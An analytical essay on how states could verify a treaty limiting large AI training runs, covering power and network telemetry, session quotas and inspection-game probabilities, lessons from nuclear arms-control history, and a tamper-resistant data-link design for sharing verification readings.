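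This suits a treaty with declared facilities fairly well, because it needs no catalogue of everything a cheat might try. The difficulty is getting the reference recording right. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the alarm goes off whenever that work runs, so the omission is easy to notice. If it includes some training, the monitor can fail to detect training without giving any sign of the failure. A monitor based on a short recording from a single day also flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so a weather simulation that somebody forgot to list would set it off just as a secret training run would. Kimpson also used one small model on one chip, while a real site serves many models to customers whose demands change by the hour.

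A probe on the cable can expose much more than a site meter can. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. A state that agreed to share "power readings" without specifying where and how often they would be taken might expose the information it wanted to protect.

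Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that identifying work from power alone would be hard if a well-resourced state tried to hide it. They thought temporary access to the code might make it feasible, because the observer could then record examples of known work. The tests of 2026 suggest they were somewhat too pessimistic about individual chips, but none of these tests monitored more than eight chips at once. Most of the researchers design or advocate verification schemes, so a trial by people who wanted the methods to fail would be very valuable.

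### How much traffic, and where it goes

Training needs far more communication than inference. A developer usually trains many copies of a model side by side, each on different data, and the copies must share their corrections after every step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion internal numbers. At two bytes per number, each copy must send and receive about 1.3 trillion bytes every step, or more than 100 billion bytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. For inference, a group of 72 chips might produce 10,000 tokens per chip per second. At two bytes per token, that is about 1.4 million bytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less than training.

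They found a similar gap on a very small real system of four A100 chips in two servers, connected by an ordinary network cable. Training moved between one and three gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about ten kilobytes a second, and image generation, the heaviest of the inference jobs, peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of one megabyte a second, which would not affect normal inference but would make large training runs impractically slow. A training method that communicates much less than usual still stood out. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for that.

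Under a treaty based on this finding, the observing state could read the traffic volume, or the two sides could physically restrict the cables and check that the restriction stays in place. Scher and Thiergart favour the restriction and think engineers could build it with minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It would burden the host more, because the host could no longer switch a site from inference to training when it liked.

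Traffic volume doesn't reveal which model is running, and it may miss some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so most of the work is inference, with a little conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether their limit would stop reinforcement learning. The pacing rule that IFP proposed would be harder still to check, because AI systems run inference both when they do research and when they help customers.

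Measuring the traffic that leaves a facility could help show what it is used for. A site that is busy with inference but sends almost nothing out is presumably working for its owner, perhaps on research. Heavy traffic to another data centre might mean that the two are sharing a training run. Both conclusions would need further evidence, but either pattern would give an observing state a reason to ask questions.

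The harm from sharing the rate of outgoing data would be mostly commercial. If all 100,000 chips served customers at the rate in the DeepSeek estimate, about two gigabytes of text would leave the site each second. Anyone who knew that figure could roughly estimate sales by dividing it by two bytes per token and multiplying the result by the published price per token.

### Traffic content and job records

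To find out which model is running, an observer needs the contents of the traffic as well as its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which are devices inspected by both sides that copy data as it passes between chips. A tap might log a sample of the requests a server receives and the answers it returns. A separate computer would then run the declared model on the same requests and check whether the answers matched. If they did not, the operator was using a different model or doing something else entirely.

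This would settle questions that no meter can, but the sample would contain users' private messages, and traffic between chips during training could include parts of the model. No government would send this data to a rival over a data link, so the comparison would have to run on a computer that both sides trust to release only the result.

Stored job records have the same problem. A record that lists only each job's start time, end time and number of chips reveals less than a sample of traffic, but it also proves little, because the operator wrote it. Testing an entry requires rerunning part of the job with the code, the data and the model. A rival with access to those would learn what the company is working on and how.

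Scher and Thiergart explain how such records could rule out a forbidden run without a check on every job. The host accounts for its chips' time, the observer confirms enough of the account, and both then check whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a violation. The example site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 69 million of them, or 32 per cent, so the observer would need to confirm a little over two thirds of the site's time. A cautious observer would allow for a cheat using the chips more efficiently. At full utilisation the run would take only 28 million chip-hours, and the observer would need to confirm 87 per cent of the site's time.

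Re-running a random sample of entries can confirm that much time without repeating all of it. If one entry in twenty is false and a re-run always exposes a false entry, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry.

Job records also make the power meter much more useful. Kimpson and colleagues found that the hidden share fell from 1.16 to 0.059 in the most favourable case, where the observer could repeat the declared work and knew the chips' operating settings. For the example site, 0.059 of capacity is about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

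### The equivalent of a 30-centimetre limit

The Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of cameras. A treaty could similarly limit the detail of telemetry by setting how often the observing state receives a reading, how long a period each reading averages over, and how many chips it combines. The resulting loss of accuracy depends heavily on what is being measured.

Traffic volume would still be useful if a state reported it only coarsely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and found that a limit on the hourly total, two gigabytes in their setup, was more reliable than a limit on momentary speed. Ordinary training at two gigabytes a second would transfer 3,600 times that limit in an hour. The host could therefore share one number an hour for each connection without revealing its minute-by-minute activity.

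To distinguish training from inference using site power, Kimpson and colleagues need at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If power rises and falls once a second, an average over a full second comes out the same every time. In their simulation, a one-second average weakened the signal about a hundredfold. A host that offered "power data every minute" would sound generous while withholding the variation needed to tell the two apart.

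Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second with the current probe, but accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Nobody has shown that this lower rate is too slow to expose a model's design, so it would be rash to treat it as safe.

The published accuracy figures for chip counters are based on one reading a second, and it is unclear how accurate the counters would be at one a minute. But Rahman and Tajdari found that five seconds of data identified training almost as well as thirty. A treaty could therefore allow short samples at scattered times, which would keep the host's daily routine mostly hidden.

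The most restrictive option would be to analyse everything on site and transmit only a verdict, such as "no training detected". In principle, this loses no accuracy at the time of the analysis. But Rahman and Tajdari's program improved greatly each time they refitted it to new forms of disguise, and an observing state that never receives the readings can't recheck them with a better program. The observing state would need the right to replace the program regularly, and the host would want to inspect every replacement.

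On this evidence, a state that wanted an agreement could reasonably offer site power readings taken twice a second, hourly traffic totals, and chip counter readings combined across large groups of chips. It should refuse to transmit high-frequency readings of electrical current from individual chips, traffic content or full job records. If it blurs any of the data, it has to do so before the data leave the building.

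### What could work now

Two reports from July 2025 reached similar conclusions about the engineering. One of them, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately and whether they could after five years of serious effort. It judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, but would need the five years before they could verify rules on what data centres may compute. Its scheme needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test sensitive material without revealing it.

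Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think each could provide meaningful evidence by itself. Staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work need little new technology. Network taps and physical sensors such as power meters could be added to existing chips, but somebody still has to design, build and test suitable versions, and the strongest taps would require new hardware next to the chips. Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view but may require replacing chips that are not secure enough. Until research advances, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around all the technical layers.

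Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their traffic monitor immediately deployable and estimate that it would take a few weeks' work. They mean a version that runs the host's software on the host's machines, and they admit that the host could trivially fake the results. That version might be enough for a company that wants to reassure its own government. Harack and colleagues set a much stricter standard because they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work.

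If the United States and China signed an agreement now, they could install power meters and start collecting traffic totals fairly soon. These measurements would provide some evidence about honest sites and make cheating harder, but neither government could yet rely on them to expose a rival determined to cheat.

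## How many sessions, and at what notice

The main reason for a treaty to cap the number of remote sessions is to limit how much a rival can learn. With human inspectors, the work itself sets a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates visits to data centres as usable today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Remote readings don't have that limit, because meters and chip counters can run all year at almost no extra cost.

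Suppose a state declares 40 server halls, each as large as the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, and the treaty counts every hall as a separate facility. If the state must accept 42 four-day sessions a year, a rival has access for 168 of the 14,600 hall-days in that year, or just over 1 per cent of the time. The quota also makes the access reciprocal, so a government can tell its companies and generals exactly how many sessions it received in return for those it gave.

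With 42 sessions, the observing state has to use them on the halls that worry it. This keeps it from reading everything and deciding later what was interesting, as it could with unlimited access, but also lets the host see which halls it suspects. The observing state can hide its suspicions by choosing some of the halls at random.

### The chance of catching a forbidden run

A few assumptions make it possible to calculate the chance that 42 sessions will catch a forbidden run. The run stays in one declared hall and lasts 90 days without a break. The observing state picks the hall and the starting date of each session at random, and the host does nothing in response.

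A four-day session overlaps with the run if it begins at any time from four days before the run starts until the run ends, which is a window of 94 days. A random date falls in that window with a probability of 94/365, and the session is in the right hall with a probability of 1/40. With S halls, a run of D days and sessions of s days, the chance that a single session overlaps with the run is:

p = (D + s) ÷ (365 × S) = 94 ÷ 14,600 ≈ 0.0064

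All q sessions in a year miss the run with a probability of (1 − p)^q, so:

chance of at least one overlap = 1 − (1 − p)^q

For 42 sessions, the number of flights the United States had to accept under Open Skies, this comes to about 24 per cent. If an AI treaty had many members and copied the Open Skies cap of one half, a single state could hold at most 21 of those sessions, and its chance would be about 13 per cent.

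Each session could also give access to the hall's stored readings from the previous 90 days. These would include only the types of telemetry allowed by the agreed measurement list, and would be kept on site until a session. This would extend the window from 94 days to 184.

| Sessions a year | Live readings only | With 90 days of stored readings |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 23% |
| 42 | 24% | 41% |
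| 108 | 50% | 75% |
| 357 | 90% | 99% |

Live sampling is a poor way to search 40 halls, but a cheat can't easily change the odds by spreading the work. If four halls shared the run and finished it in a quarter of the time, the chance that any of 42 sessions overlapped with it would be 26 per cent, almost the same as before, because the run would still occupy about as many hall-days.

Stored readings for a full year would remove the element of luck. The observing state could hold one session in each of the 40 halls and still have two left over, and it would have readings for every declared hall on every day, provided that no hall waited more than a year between sessions. (A run at a site the host never declared would escape all of this.)

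The drawback of holding only one session per hall each year is delay. In about three cases out of four, no session would fall within the 90-day run, and the observing state would learn of the run only after it had ended, on average about four and a half months later. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, argues that discovering a run after the model has been trained and copied gives a government "information, not a warning".

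A year of readings would also largely defeat the purpose of the quota, since the rival would see the whole year instead of 1 per cent of it. Daley notes that even summary figures may show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and that the host must worry about what better AI systems might infer from data a rival has kept. A sensible compromise would be to keep coarse readings for the year, such as hourly traffic totals, and allow finer ones only during a session.

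A session that overlaps with a training run may also fail to detect it, because the instruments may not recognise the work as training. If they recognise a disguised run only half the time, 42 sessions are worth about as much as 21. Even a perfect reading would show only a small part of the run. In four days, the example hall performs about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the 10^26 threshold, which would be legal by itself. The treaty therefore needs a rule that a short reading can test. Daley's reference case requires states to declare any training run above a threshold in advance, so a hall training at full scale without a declaration would at least be grounds for questions. Stored readings could then help to answer them by showing how long the training had gone on.

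### Dividing sessions between unequal industries

Equal entitlements, as in Open Skies, would work badly for AI if one party had many more data centres. Suppose one state has 40 halls, the other has 10, and each may hold 20 live sessions a year. The state with 40 halls would have a 41 per cent chance that one of its sessions overlapped with a forbidden run in its rival's halls, while the rival's chance would be only 12 per cent.

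The two could instead agree on one session per hall. The smaller state would then conduct 40 sessions and the larger one 10, and each would have a chance of about 23 per cent. The larger state's negotiators would struggle to defend a treaty under which their country accepts four times as many sessions as it conducts. But each side wants assurance from the treaty, and on that measure the second arrangement is the fair one.

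A quota set as a ratio also grows with the number of halls. If that number doubled and the quota stayed at 42, the chance of an overlap would fall from 24 to 13 per cent without anyone breaking a rule.

The parties would still have to agree on what to count. Satellites can find most large sites, but if each site added one session to the passive quota, a host could reduce its quota by putting ten halls on one campus. The number of chips is closer to what the treaty limits, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could be counting chips by their unique identifiers in less than a year. But a chip count ignores differences in speed, and the parties would have to argue over how to correct for them with each new generation of hardware.

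Electrical capacity in megawatts is easier to check from outside and harder to hide by moving walls. But a country with less efficient chips would have to accept more sessions for the same amount of computing. That unfairness seems tolerable, and the parties could adjust for it at an annual review. A reasonable starting point would be one session a year for every 140 megawatts, roughly what the example hall draws.

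### Three days are enough to stop a run

The calculation assumed that the host does nothing when it learns of a session, but a cheat would react. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can restart it after a fault. If the host had 72 hours' notice, as under Open Skies, it could stop a forbidden run shortly before the session, use the hall to answer customers' requests for four days and then resume the run. The 24 per cent chance of an overlap would then no longer be a chance of detection. With 42 sessions spread over 40 halls, the host would have to pause only about 0.27 times during an average run, so it would lose about one day in 90.

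Keeping the choice of hall secret until the last moment, as Open Skies crews did with their routes, would not help much. A host that knew only the starting time could pause the forbidden run then and resume it once the observing state had named a different hall. It would have to pause the run about ten times in 90 days, perhaps for a few minutes each time.

Stored readings solve most of this problem, and they don't have to go back very far. Suppose a session includes the readings from the week before it. The host had notice for only the last three of those days, so the first four show what the hall was doing when nobody expected a visit. Those four days restore the 24 per cent chance of an overlap. The readings may also expose the pause, because they would show steady training followed by a switch to other work just before the session.

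All this depends on readings that the host can't edit. If the host keeps them on its own computer, 72 hours' notice also gives it plenty of time to rewrite a week of readings.

With sound records, the observing state could be generous about notice. The host may have good reasons for wanting it, such as moving military work out of a hall before a rival starts taking detailed readings. Under a rule based only on live readings, the move would look exactly like cheating. If the stored readings were coarse enough to protect the military work but fine enough to show training, the host could have its three days' notice and the observing state would lose little.

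### A host can count the sessions

A quota also lets the host see when the observing state has run out of sessions. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events. He wrote the study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and used earthquakes under a nuclear test ban as one example. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the analysis to a cheat who may break the rules more than once.

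In the smallest version, the year has two halves and the observing state has one session. A session always exposes a violation committed in the same half-year, and the host loses as much from exposure as he would gain from a successful violation. Choosing the date by coin toss is a mistake, because a patient host can wait to see whether the session comes in the first half. If it does, which happens half the time, he can cheat safely in the second.

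The observing state should hold the session in the first half with a probability of only one third. A host that cheats at once then succeeds two thirds of the time and fails one third of the time, for an average gain of one third. A host that waits can cheat safely one third of the time, when the session has already taken place, and otherwise complies. Its average gain is also one third, so it no longer profits from waiting.

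In von Stengel's general solution, the optimal probability of inspecting in any period depends on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have gone unnoticed. The observing state can therefore follow the schedule without knowing whether the host has already cheated.

The inspector does even better if it publicly commits to a random schedule in advance. In this version of the game, a host that would be worse off if caught obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A treaty could provide for this fairly easily by having both sides witness a random draw of the schedule, with the results kept sealed.

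The host will be tempted again once the observing state has used its last session. If the observing state has used all 42 by the end of October, the host has two months without any sessions. Stored readings would help with this too, because the observing state could open the November and December readings during its January sessions.

### Three inspections or seven

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests, they failed to agree on the number of yearly inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and said that the West only wanted to send in spies.

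According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, again accepted inspections in a letter to President John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but no more than two or three. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official summary of the American records, mentions disagreement within Kennedy's administration over how many inspections it needed.

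The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued at the time that the difference between seven and three inspections "cannot have a qualitative significance for either nation". The theory of inspections suggests this was too dismissive. Suppose a year brings twelve suspicious tremors and the inspecting state must decide about each one before the next arrives. With the best schedule, and under the same assumptions as in the two-period example, it would catch a secret test at the first tremor 22 per cent of the time with three inspections and 45 per cent with seven. The real number of tremors was probably much larger, which would lower both figures, but seven inspections would still have caught considerably more tests than three.

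No seismologist could say whether a 45 per cent risk would deter a government that was willing to take a 22 per cent one. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept, and he expects the same dispute over AI. The parties will have to decide how large a hidden run they must be able to find, with what probability and how soon. He warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

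Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, tried to get around the deadlock by proposing a separate quota for the Kurile Islands. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred there and in Kamchatka, remote areas in the far east with few military secrets. His *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* proposed 15 inspections over five years for the entire Soviet Union, which matched Khrushchev's three a year, and another 10 for the Kuriles alone. The Soviet side had objected that a five-year total would let the Americans use every inspection in the first year and then break the treaty, so Wiesner added yearly ceilings of four on the first quota and three on the second. The United States could have held up to seven inspections in one year, while the nationwide quota would still have averaged Khrushchev's three.

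Around the same time, the American and British ambassadors took a simpler version to Khrushchev. The press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described it as 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

An AI treaty could borrow Wiesner's method. A host might accept a large quota of sessions for halls that serve ordinary customers and a small one for halls that also do military work. Setting quotas over several years would let the observing state save sessions for a suspicious period, and a yearly ceiling would stop it from using them all before withdrawing from the treaty. Unlike earthquakes, though, forbidden training can be moved, and a cheating host would move it to the halls with the small quota. The treaty would therefore also have to limit the computing power in those halls.

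The negotiators also argued about unattended seismic stations on Soviet soil, which are closer to remote telemetry than the inspections are. Here, too, the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. Wiesner thought Kennedy could accept three stations or none, because they would add little to what American instruments already detected from outside. Instruments inside a data centre would be much harder to give up, because satellites can't replace them.

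None of these ideas produced an agreement. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for on-site inspections. If the United States and China reached the same deadlock over sessions, they might well limit only what satellites can check, such as the size of data centres, and leave the workload unrestricted.

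There is a good argument for accepting a small number of sessions when that is what is offered. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements had weaker predecessors. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the more important long-range ones. Baker recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system, designed so that the parties can quickly close its gaps once they have the political will.

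### One missile launch a year

Access can also shrink from one treaty to the next. START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required both sides to share nearly all the telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits in flight) from their missile tests. Its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced this to telemetry from at most five launches a year for each side, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The published decisions of the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission for 2012 to 2019 all set the number at one.

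The country that launched the missiles chose which launch to share. It had to transmit openly on any flight it might share, but it could encrypt or otherwise conceal the telemetry from other flights. The telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published, gave both sides 60 days after the commission's yearly decision to exchange their recordings, simultaneously and through diplomatic channels. In 2016 the commission did not decide until 19 April, so a recording from January 2015 could have been 17 months old when it arrived.

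Such an exchange could not verify a limit on AI training. A host that chose its own session would choose an innocent one, and most forbidden runs would be over long before the data arrived. These weaknesses were tolerable under New START because the treaty didn't restrict new types of missile, so neither side needed the telemetry to check its limits. They used satellites and 18 short-notice inspections a year for that. Critics still disliked the low number of telemetry exchanges, and The Daily Signal called a single exchange a bad precedent for later negotiations.

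The annex is more useful as a guide to handing over technical data in a form a rival can read. Each recording came with a description of its format, down to the order of the bits, and an explanation of any gaps. The recipient could buy the playback equipment and send up to 14 people for training. If it complained that a recording was incomplete, the other side had to explain or send a new one. The annex excluded data from the re-entry vehicles, the part of the missile that carries the warhead. An AI treaty could similarly list the data that no session may access and require the host to account for every missing hour.

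The exchange no longer exists. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending telemetry, and the United States did the same in response, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In Shenzhen that November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

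After Russia suspended New START in 2023, American intelligence could still follow its missiles. It concluded that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. Satellites would help much less if a host ended its AI sessions. The observing state would do well to treat a suspension as a warning in itself and decide in advance how to respond.

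### Alarms in place of accusations

Under a quota, the observing government has to decide to look. Many treaties also let a state demand a special inspection when it suspects a violation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states tend not to use this right against a violator with a powerful protector (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala, 2026). They want an unusual pattern of computing to trigger the inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

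Their proposed treaty would have many members and its own corps of inspectors. A monitoring network would continuously track electricity data, chip exports, cloud use and any telemetry operators volunteered, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. A treaty between only the United States and China would have no small members violating it under a larger country's protection, but either government might still hesitate to demand a session during trade talks. An automatic rule would remove the need for that decision.

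The record of past treaties is less encouraging for a remote-access treaty between two rivals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that when a treaty has only two parties, they nearly always inspect each other directly. But international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. It would therefore be unusual for two rivals to monitor each other's data centres remotely.

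Rivals have accepted continuous observation before, though by inspectors on site rather than remotely. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. An AI treaty could likewise put the few largest halls under constant watch and reserve the quota for the others.

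An automatic trigger also has to avoid calling sessions over false alarms. At the false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues found in their simulated five-minute power traces, 40 halls would produce about 115 false alarms a day, and no host would accept a session for each. Suppose the trigger requires fifteen alarms from one hall in a day. A compliant hall would average three, and if false alarms occurred independently, the 40 halls together would produce a false trigger less than once a century. An undisguised training run would set off more than 270 alarms a day.

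The alarms would not be fully independent, because a legitimate job with a similar rhythm could set them off all day. The host and the observing state would have to examine such jobs together and adjust the trigger. A cheat who knew the rule could also disguise a run well enough to stay under fifteen. The trigger therefore can't replace sessions at random times, which a cheat can't design a run to evade.

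A device in the hall could run the trigger's test and transmit only the alarm, so the host would not have to send its readings abroad all year. The alarm would open a session outside the quota. The host would still reveal detailed readings on only a small fraction of days, and the observing state would have a reason to look within a day of a careless violation starting. Because the rule opens the session, neither government has to accuse the other of cheating before seeing the data.

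## How the connection is secured and who holds the data

The session schedules only work if the host can't rewrite its stored readings, and no host would accept a data link that lets a rival into its network. Each side also has good reason to distrust devices the other has built. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, working draft, June 2026) offers a detailed design for this situation.

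He assumes a worst case in which the host government is secretly breaking the agreement with the help of all its companies, and the observing state wants to steal the host's models. Both have the best hackers in the world, but getting caught would be too damaging for either. One failed attempt exposes a secret attacker, so it cannot keep trying as an open attacker can. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. If that harm is ten times the gain, a detection chance a little above 10 per cent is enough.

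In Cankaya's design, telemetry stays on site, and only fingerprints of the data and the results of checks leave. With a few changes, the same path could carry telemetry that the treaty parties agreed to share.

### From the cable to the archive

Suppose the host has agreed to share how much traffic crosses one cable each hour. A fibre splitter, made of strands of glass fused together, diverts part of the light carrying that traffic to a monitoring device and lets the rest continue. The splitter has no electronics in which anyone could hide a program, so both sides can examine it under a microscope or in a laboratory.

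The monitoring device, a network tap, counts the bytes and converts each group of data packets into a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long stretch of data from its hash.

The host fears theft at the tap, because customers' messages and sometimes parts of a model pass through it. Cankaya therefore wants a tap that nobody can reprogram and that never interprets the content. The observing state fears that some traffic will bypass the tap, perhaps by radio, by sound or along the power line. It could install sensors, filters and jammers, but Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden links below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That is far too slow for sharing a large training run between sites. But even one kilobit a second carries about 60 tokens a second, faster than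 a person can read, so a host could secretly query a forbidden model and get the answers out.

The tap then signs each hash with a secret key to show which device produced it. The observing state won't trust a signing chip made by the host, and the host won't trust a foreign one. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He therefore abandons shared chips and has the host run its own processor on a copy of the same traffic, so that the host can detect if the observing state's tap sends out anything except the correct hashes.

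The observing state receives hashes of the data immediately, while the host keeps the data itself. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because if the host later changes the data, it will no longer match the hashes. A host with 72 hours' notice of a session could not rewrite last week's readings undetected, and would have had to falsify them as they were taken.

A single number needs extra protection when it is hashed, because an observer can hash guesses until one matches. If an hourly traffic total has ten trillion possible values, a computer that tests a billion a second will find the right one in less than three hours. The host can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the reading before hashing it, and storing the two together.

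Traffic content takes far more storage than telemetry. A year of site power readings, taken twice a second, would fit on a memory stick. If the example hall sent out two gigabytes of text a second, 90 days of it would fill about 780 disks of 20 terabytes each. Cankaya's cost estimate allows for total traffic up to a hundred times larger than the text, which would take 78,000 disks. The observing state worries that the host could delete records, so in Cankaya's design a host that can't produce a record on request fails the test.

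### Out of the building and into a sealed room

The reading leaves over a one-way link, or data diode. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser, so the observing state can't use the link to send commands into the host's network. The host would need that assurance to rule out sabotage.

A rigged device could still leak stolen data by encoding it in tiny delays between messages or in slight changes to the light. The host therefore passes everything through its own gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the messages in batches or at random times. Because the gateway could alter the readings, another splitter returns a copy of its output to the observing state's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

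Telemetry can leak data in a way that hashes can't, because the host can recompute a hash exactly, but two power meters never match to the last digit. Suppose a foreign meter reports twice a second, and the host can't confirm the last four bits of each reading. The meter could smuggle out eight bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 32 seconds. The host should cut off any digits that its own meter can't confirm. For a similar reason, Cankaya doesn't let the taps send their own timestamps.

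Even a perfect reading can't show that the host described the job truthfully, so the observing state picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends its choice in over another one-way link. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. There, at least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the declared job and compare their results. The observing state's control chip gives its computer the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so a sabotaged computer can't just repeat it.

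If everything matches, the room releases only the list of hashes it checked. The host still has to limit how many breakdowns it accepts, because a foreign computer can be rigged to leak one bit with each breakdown.

If the rerun gives a different answer, either the host lied or something malfunctioned. Cankaya leaves it to others to design a way of investigating such cases. This is a serious gap, because a cheating host would blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the observing state treats every malfunction as a violation.

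The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the facility. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the observing state can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one record in a thousand is false. Cankaya also considers replacing the room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. He estimates that, with current methods, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a fairly small model. If none of those requests broke the rules, the share of all requests that did would be limited to 0.028 per cent, but on his example fleet of 200,000 chips that could still be almost five million requests a day.

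Sampling also covers only what the taps recorded. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses part of this problem by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The amount of information it can't predict is the most that a cheat could smuggle out from undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap in which mutually distrusting processors check each other's hashes, but its scope excludes undeclared computers.

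### What exists today

Many of the parts exist, but nobody has put them together. Cankaya lists earlier work and open problems for each.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; the Frankfurt stock exchange operator used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network | Proof that passive splitters work on the fastest cables inside AI clusters |
| Fast hashing in simple hardware | Research designs | A commercial product, as far as Cankaya knows |
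| Filter for hidden messages in traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
| Exact recomputation | His own software demonstration on a small model | A fast version for large models |
| Isolated checking room | Systems that analyse radiation from nuclear warheads and show inspectors only a yes or no | A version for AI, tested by hostile experts |
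| Shielding against radio and power-line leaks | Secure rooms for government secrets | Something cheap enough for a whole data centre |

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects a scalable system to take a few years of intense effort. It notes that some recent Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, but considers this sufficient only for low-sensitivity work. The Oxford estimate seems more realistic for the full system, because several parts in the table exist only as research designs or prototypes. A host could share power readings and traffic totals much sooner, because these measurements require neither exact recomputation nor the isolated room.

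Remote access would also need people on site. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards continuously watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and that inspectors occasionally check a random sample of the parts. He doesn't expect seals to replace physical guarding in the foreseeable future. A data link therefore wouldn't allow a host to keep foreign inspectors out, which it might want to do, perhaps because it suspected them of spying.

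### Sensors whose data go to everyone

States have already built a global network of authenticated sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects readings from more than 300 facilities that monitor the ground, oceans and air for signs of nuclear explosions, including airborne radioactive material. As the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains, digital signatures and satellite timestamps show that nobody has altered the data in transit. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, had recommended public-key signatures for authenticating the data. These let every member check readings that only the station can sign, whereas anyone able to check a reading with a shared secret key could also forge one.

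All members have the right to the raw data as well as the analysis. Computers send out a first list of events within an hour, and analysts send a corrected one within two days. The organisation supplies the evidence, and each government decides whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The organisation also gives software and training to states that lack their own experts, so that they can use the data.

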